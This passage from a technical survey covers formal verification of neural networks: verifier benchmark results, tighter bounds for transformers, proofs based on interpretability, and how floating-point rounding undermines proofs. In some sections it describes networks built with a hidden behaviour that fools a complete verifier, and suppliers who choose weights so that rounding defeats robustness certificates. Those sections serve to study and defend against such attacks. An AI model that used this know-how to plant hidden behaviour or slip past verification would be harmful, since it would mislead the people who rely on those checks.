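The 3-SAT networks encode formulas with up to 100 variables, using a construction much like the one in the previous section's hardness proof. Three tools settled all 100 formulas. PyRAT found a solution for each of the 50 formulas that had one, but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

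### Training for verification

Training can matter more than anything else. Ladner and colleagues describe a new benchmark of image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be provably robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
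| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The largest CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 2017, also for changes of 8/255, was only 27% accurate. Accurate networks can now be verified for small changes, but time limits have started to affect how they compare. The wide network at 2/255 has the lower percentage of images proved robust, but it would lead by 74.6% to 72.6% if all the images that timed out were robust.

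Networks that were not trained to be easy to verify are much harder. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs. For changes of up to 0.026 per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 33% of the images robust with a limit of 10 seconds and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Another 10% were misclassified or open to attack, so half the images were still undecided at the longer limit. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify but was only 29% accurate, α,β-CROWN took 2 seconds per image and left none undecided.

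More time helps little because the number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time, while the number it needs can double with each extra neuron. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the full MILP also proved the property for 40% of the images on the 500-ReLU network, but took about six times as long. According to Liao and colleagues, a mixed approach that uses the full MILP to tighten the bounds of the first neurons before splitting works only up to about 2,000 ReLUs.

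The paper's own method, Hybrid MILP, uses many small integer programs. It first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the rest, it computes tight bounds for each neuron in turn with a partial MILP, which gives only a few earlier neurons a 0-1 variable and leaves the others relaxed.

The main difficulty is choosing those few neurons. Hybrid MILP solves one linear program without 0-1 variables and uses the resulting neuron values to calculate the most that encoding each neuron exactly could improve the bound. If this maximum is small, the neuron can safely stay relaxed. The method needs about a sixth as many 0-1 variables as an earlier selection rule for the same accuracy.

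On six networks without special training for verification, α,β-CROWN left 20% to 58% of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds. Hybrid MILP, which applies the exact encoding to a few neurons at a time, reduced this to 8% to 15% and took 46 to about 420 seconds per image on average. The largest network had 16,634 ReLUs and about 2 million parameters, so the exact encoding is still useful on networks of this size when applied this way.

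### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, use a simpler kind of normalization than usual, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They are harder to verify because a verifier has to bound the softmax weights and the products of queries and keys, as well as the ReLUs.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve one part of the softmax problem exactly. Suppose an attention layer averages the values 0, 1 and 2, and the verifier knows only that each score lies between 0 and 1. To bound the output, it needs the smallest possible average. They prove that a minimum always occurs with the scores of the smallest values at their upper limits and the other scores at their lower limits. The verifier therefore has to try only these four cases:

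| Scores at their upper limit | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The score for 0 | 0.636 |
| The scores for 0 and 1 | 0.733 |
| All three | 1 |

The minimum is 0.636. For 128 positions, there are 129 cases to try instead of 2^128. No method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give a tighter bound. But the scores all depend on the same input, so some combinations within these ranges may never occur, and the bound for the whole network can still be loose.

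The method raised the share of images with a robustness proof in several small models that divide an image into patches:

| Task | Largest change per pixel | Standard linear bounds | With the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, with ordinary layers after attention | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

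The digit rows count only images that the model classified correctly. The gains are large, but the robustness proven for ten-digit classification is still far below that for ReLU networks. Tjeng and colleagues proved robustness for about 95% of MNIST images with changes five times as large, although they used networks trained for robustness.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on products. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q·k is at most q and at most k. It is also at least 0 and at least q + k − 1. Earlier work always used one fixed upper bound and one fixed lower bound, such as q and 0. The tighter bounds combine both of each kind:

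ReLU(q + k − 1) ≤ q·k ≤ q − ReLU(q − k)

The lower bound is the neuron h2 from the running example, with q and k as its inputs. Once the bounds are in this form, the verifier can relax the ReLUs with the linear functions above and optimize the slopes of those functions.

Liu and colleagues tested the new bounds on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. The property is that the predicted sentiment stays the same when the vectors of chosen words move by up to some distance. A proof covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within that distance of the original word's vector. The new bounds were more precise on most of the 1,400 tasks but slower to compute.

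### What the proofs say

Most of these proofs show only that small changes to an image do not change its label, not that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image a cat is robust on every image, so Kaulen's table counts only images that are both robust and correctly classified.

Verifiers can also check other properties that can be written as conditions on the inputs and outputs. In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions about the stability of a flight controller in a network model of a drone. Other benchmarks test whether a larger input always gives a larger output. This is a condition on two runs of the same network, and the competition's new specification format can express it directly.

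Researchers can also use one network to define a property of another. In a benchmark on slanted handwriting, one network generates slanted versions of a digit and another classifies them. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 of the benchmark's questions, but a proof covers only the slanted versions that the first network can generate.

Nobody has written a comparable formula for honesty or harmlessness. One could define a harmful answer as one that a second network flags, but any errors in that network would then carry over into the proof. The proof would also have to cover the language model itself, which is far larger and more complex than the transformers above.

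### Weaker guarantees for language models

A more modest option is to verify a small filter around the language model. The safeNLP benchmark contains two such filters, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers. The property to verify is that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the vectors for generated variations of a sentence.

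In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions. It proved the property for 433 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 647, even though the designers had trained the filters on these boxes. A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces, so it does not always matter in practice. A paraphrase can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

Statistical bounds can be computed without access to the weights. If a model passes n independent random tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. It holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

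The developers of the verifier NNV added a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues count 19 of NNV's answers as wrong when they allow a small tolerance for rounding.

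A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs while the model is in use and can block them. If the blocking works, no flagged output reaches the user. This guarantee does not cover harmful outputs that the monitor misses.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

The verifiers above don't require an explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues asked whether such an explanation can shorten a proof. They studied small transformers with one attention layer that take a few numbers and output the largest, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs.

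Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The longest proof runs the model on all of them. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case fills the remaining places with copies of a single distracting number. This leaves 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations of these three numbers, each with a few possible numbers of copies.

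The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave better bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained model follows its mechanism only approximately, and a short proof has to assume all the small deviations add up in the worst possible way.

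In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to networks that combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which give 14,400 possible pairs. For 45% of the networks, their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about 30% of the time it took to check every pair. The subcircuit search by Hadad and colleagues (2026) also connects proofs with explanations, but it does not reduce the work of verification, because the verifier still has to bound the full network.

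## Does a proof about the rewritten network hold for the network that runs?

Most of the proofs in the previous section are about networks that compute with real numbers. Computers usually use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds each result to fit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. A property proved for the real-number network can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs.

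### How rounding changes a sum

Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives a number halfway between the two, which the standard rule rounds back to 2^24. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, is therefore 0. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

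The errors are usually much smaller than this. At the input (1, 0.00000005), the running example should output 0.99999995. In single precision, x1 + x2 rounds to 1, so the output is 1. If outputs of 0.5 or more count as class 1, an error of this size can change the class only when the output is extremely close to 0.5.

Rounding can also break a general property of a function, such as monotonicity. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation x/(1 + |x|), which always rises with x in real arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because 1 + |x| rounds up at the second input and makes the denominator too large.

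### Rounding inside the solver

The first problem is that a solver can make its own rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) studied MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. The network and the solver both used double precision, but a solver rearranges the problem, so it may add the same numbers in a different order and get a different result.

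Zombori and colleagues designed networks to exploit this difference. They started from the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had found that exactly 4.38% of test images were misclassified or open to attack. They added a hidden behaviour that a small, allowed change to any image could trigger. This raised the correct figure to 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by up to about one part in a billion before verification. This did not affect the original network's accuracy or verification results. In the network with the hidden behaviour, it disabled that behaviour about half the time. In a case where the behaviour survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

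### Verifying in one precision and running in another

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that proofs can also fail for networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, whose solver uses double precision. They then ran the networks in single precision with five convolution implementations, which round differently.

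They took 32 images from each dataset and darkened each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the allowed input with the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by tiny amounts. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, this produced a misclassified input that the verifier had ruled out. Of these cases, 66 were from CIFAR-10 and 16 from MNIST.

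The incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so it rarely certifies an input with a tiny margin. But Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN give a wrong result when they chose the network's weights.

Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a slightly larger change than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because nobody has proved that the rounding errors are smaller than the difference. A solver that uses exact fractions would avoid rounding errors of its own, but it would probably be slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Another option is to round every bound in the safe direction and add an allowance for the network's rounding. That allowance depends on the implementation, so switching to a faster convolution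 method can invalidate the proof.

### When the order of operations varies

The third problem is that runs of the same network on the same input can give different results, even if the verifier makes no errors and both sides use the same precision. *TAO* (2025) attributes these differences to the order of additions, to software that merges several operations into one, and to scheduling. Its protocol for checking another party's computation therefore accepts results within a tolerance instead of requiring identical bits.

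Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic and its variants, the usual ways to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. For example, interval arithmetic that computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right gives 1, the correct real answer. But a chip that adds 2^24 and 1 first, in single precision, gives 0, which is outside the bounds.

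They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the operations, and all of the verifiers gave wrong results. Verifiers that pass rigorous bounds through the layers avoid the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited, but they can still be wrong about networks like these.

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. There are more than 34 million ways to group the additions of ten numbers, and a neuron can add thousands. A verifier can avoid trying them all by using a standard bound that holds for every order. The rounding error of a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. In single precision, u is 2^(−24). The bound can be loose. For the sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24, it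 is about 4, while the actual error is at most 1.

### Checking the program itself

Software verifiers analyse a program's code, including how each operation rounds. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks written in C, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answer to each task was known, and about half the programs violated their stated property. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task:

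| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the tasks and wrong on 3%. PeSCo's ten errors were the most serious, because it declared faulty programs safe. The other tools' errors were all false alarms.

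Size is the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, which had at most ten inputs, but less than 10% of the tasks in each category of whole networks. For controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC answered 80 of the 296 tasks and no other tool answered any.

Mathematical functions such as the exponential are also a problem because their rounding depends on the software library. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on the affected tasks disappeared. But most of the answers CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave on those tasks were wrong.

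ESBMC's 2026 version made no errors, down from ten in the 2025 version, but it solved only 114 tasks, down from 231.

### Certificates that leave room for rounding

Murray's method adds an allowance for rounding to a simple robustness check. The check uses a Lipschitz constant L. If the input moves by a distance d, the margin between two classes changes by at most L·d. A margin larger than L·ε therefore proves that no input within distance ε changes the class. One can calculate L by multiplying the layers' spectral norms, which measure the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

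In the running example, the norms are 2 and √5, so L is about 4.47. At (1, 0) the output is 0.5 above the threshold, which proves robustness up to a straight-line distance of 0.11. The true limit on the whole plane is about 0.35. One might expect a gap this large to cover rounding error as well.

Murray tested this on a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. For three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, a search found false certificates, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none among the test images. Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors larger. The certifier still certified most test images, but the search found 24 false certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

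A larger L would not solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's check instead requires the margin to exceed L·ε + E, where E bounds the effect of rounding at every input within distance ε. It rejected all the certificates that the searches had refuted. The table gives the share of test inputs that the check certified:

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measured values |
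|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The last column uses a tighter E, computed from values measured in a double-precision run of the network. CIFAR-10 loses the most, although its network has the same design as the one for 62 classes of characters, which loses little. CIFAR-10's inputs are much larger relative to the allowed change, and larger inputs produce larger rounding errors.

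The method certified nothing at 16 bits. A layer that adds 3,072 numbers with u = 1/2048 has n·u = 1.5, so the bound on the error can exceed the sum. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats, as Manino and colleagues note. Many chips add 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, and Murray suggests modelling this to get useful bounds. A proof checker has verified the theory, but the theory does not yet cover merged operations or hardware-specific routines. The experiments used a separate implementation that has no formal proof.

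An integer program can also allow for rounding by replacing the equation for a neuron's total with a range that covers the possible error. The encoding is then a relaxation of the running network, not an exact reformulation. Murray describes a verifier that does this, FMIPVerify, whose developers tested it on images of only 7 by 7 pixels.

### Whole-number arithmetic

Fixed-point networks avoid most of these problems by storing every number as a whole number of small steps. With steps of 1/4, for example, 6.125 is stored as 24 steps, which equals 6. Whole-number addition is exact in any order as long as no result is too large for the format. Rounding happens only at known points, such as after a multiplication, when the program divides by a power of two and drops the remainder.

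An integer program can express this rounding exactly. Halving a whole number a and rounding down gives the only whole number r with 2r ≤ a ≤ 2r + 1. For a = 69, r = 34. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) presents a verifier that encodes fixed-point operations exactly. In most cases, it was about ten times as fast as earlier methods that reason about individual bits. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better scalability than earlier work for networks converted with the PyTorch library.

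The proof has to be about the network after its conversion to fixed point, because a property can hold in floating point but fail in fixed point, as a small example from Mistry and colleagues shows. The chip must also round and handle overflow exactly as the encoding assumes. The translation is then an exact reformulation of the network that runs. Binarised networks are the simplest case. In principle, every finite-precision network has an exact Boolean circuit, though usually a huge one.

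Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of one step size and every weight is a multiple of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. As long as the total error is less than half that amount, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

### Ordinary networks and untrusted ones

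For an ordinary network in single precision, rounding is a minor concern when the margin is comfortable. Murray's search found no false certificates at standard distances, and Jia and Rinard found some only after moving images to the edge of what the verifier could prove. When Manino and colleagues converted 208 properties with known counterexamples from the verification competition into C, the counterexamples still worked for all but two.

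Searches can miss counterexamples, so it is safer to compare the margin with a bound on the rounding error. An integer-programming verifier can report the smallest margin it finds over all allowed inputs. If that margin is 0.1 and rounding in the solver and the network can change it by at most 0.00001, rounding cannot change the class. A margin of 0.000001 would be too small to rule that out. Lower precision requires a larger margin. At 16 bits, Murray found false certificates at distances up to 0.009, thousands of times as large as in single precision.

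If the network's supplier may want to deceive the user, a large margin in real arithmetic is no protection, because the supplier can choose weights that make the rounding errors as large as the margin. Ordinary testing may not reveal this. Murray's altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The user needs either a check that accounts for rounding on the system that will run the network or a network that uses only whole numbers. Murray's rounding-aware check certified no images at the standard distances for any of the altered networks.
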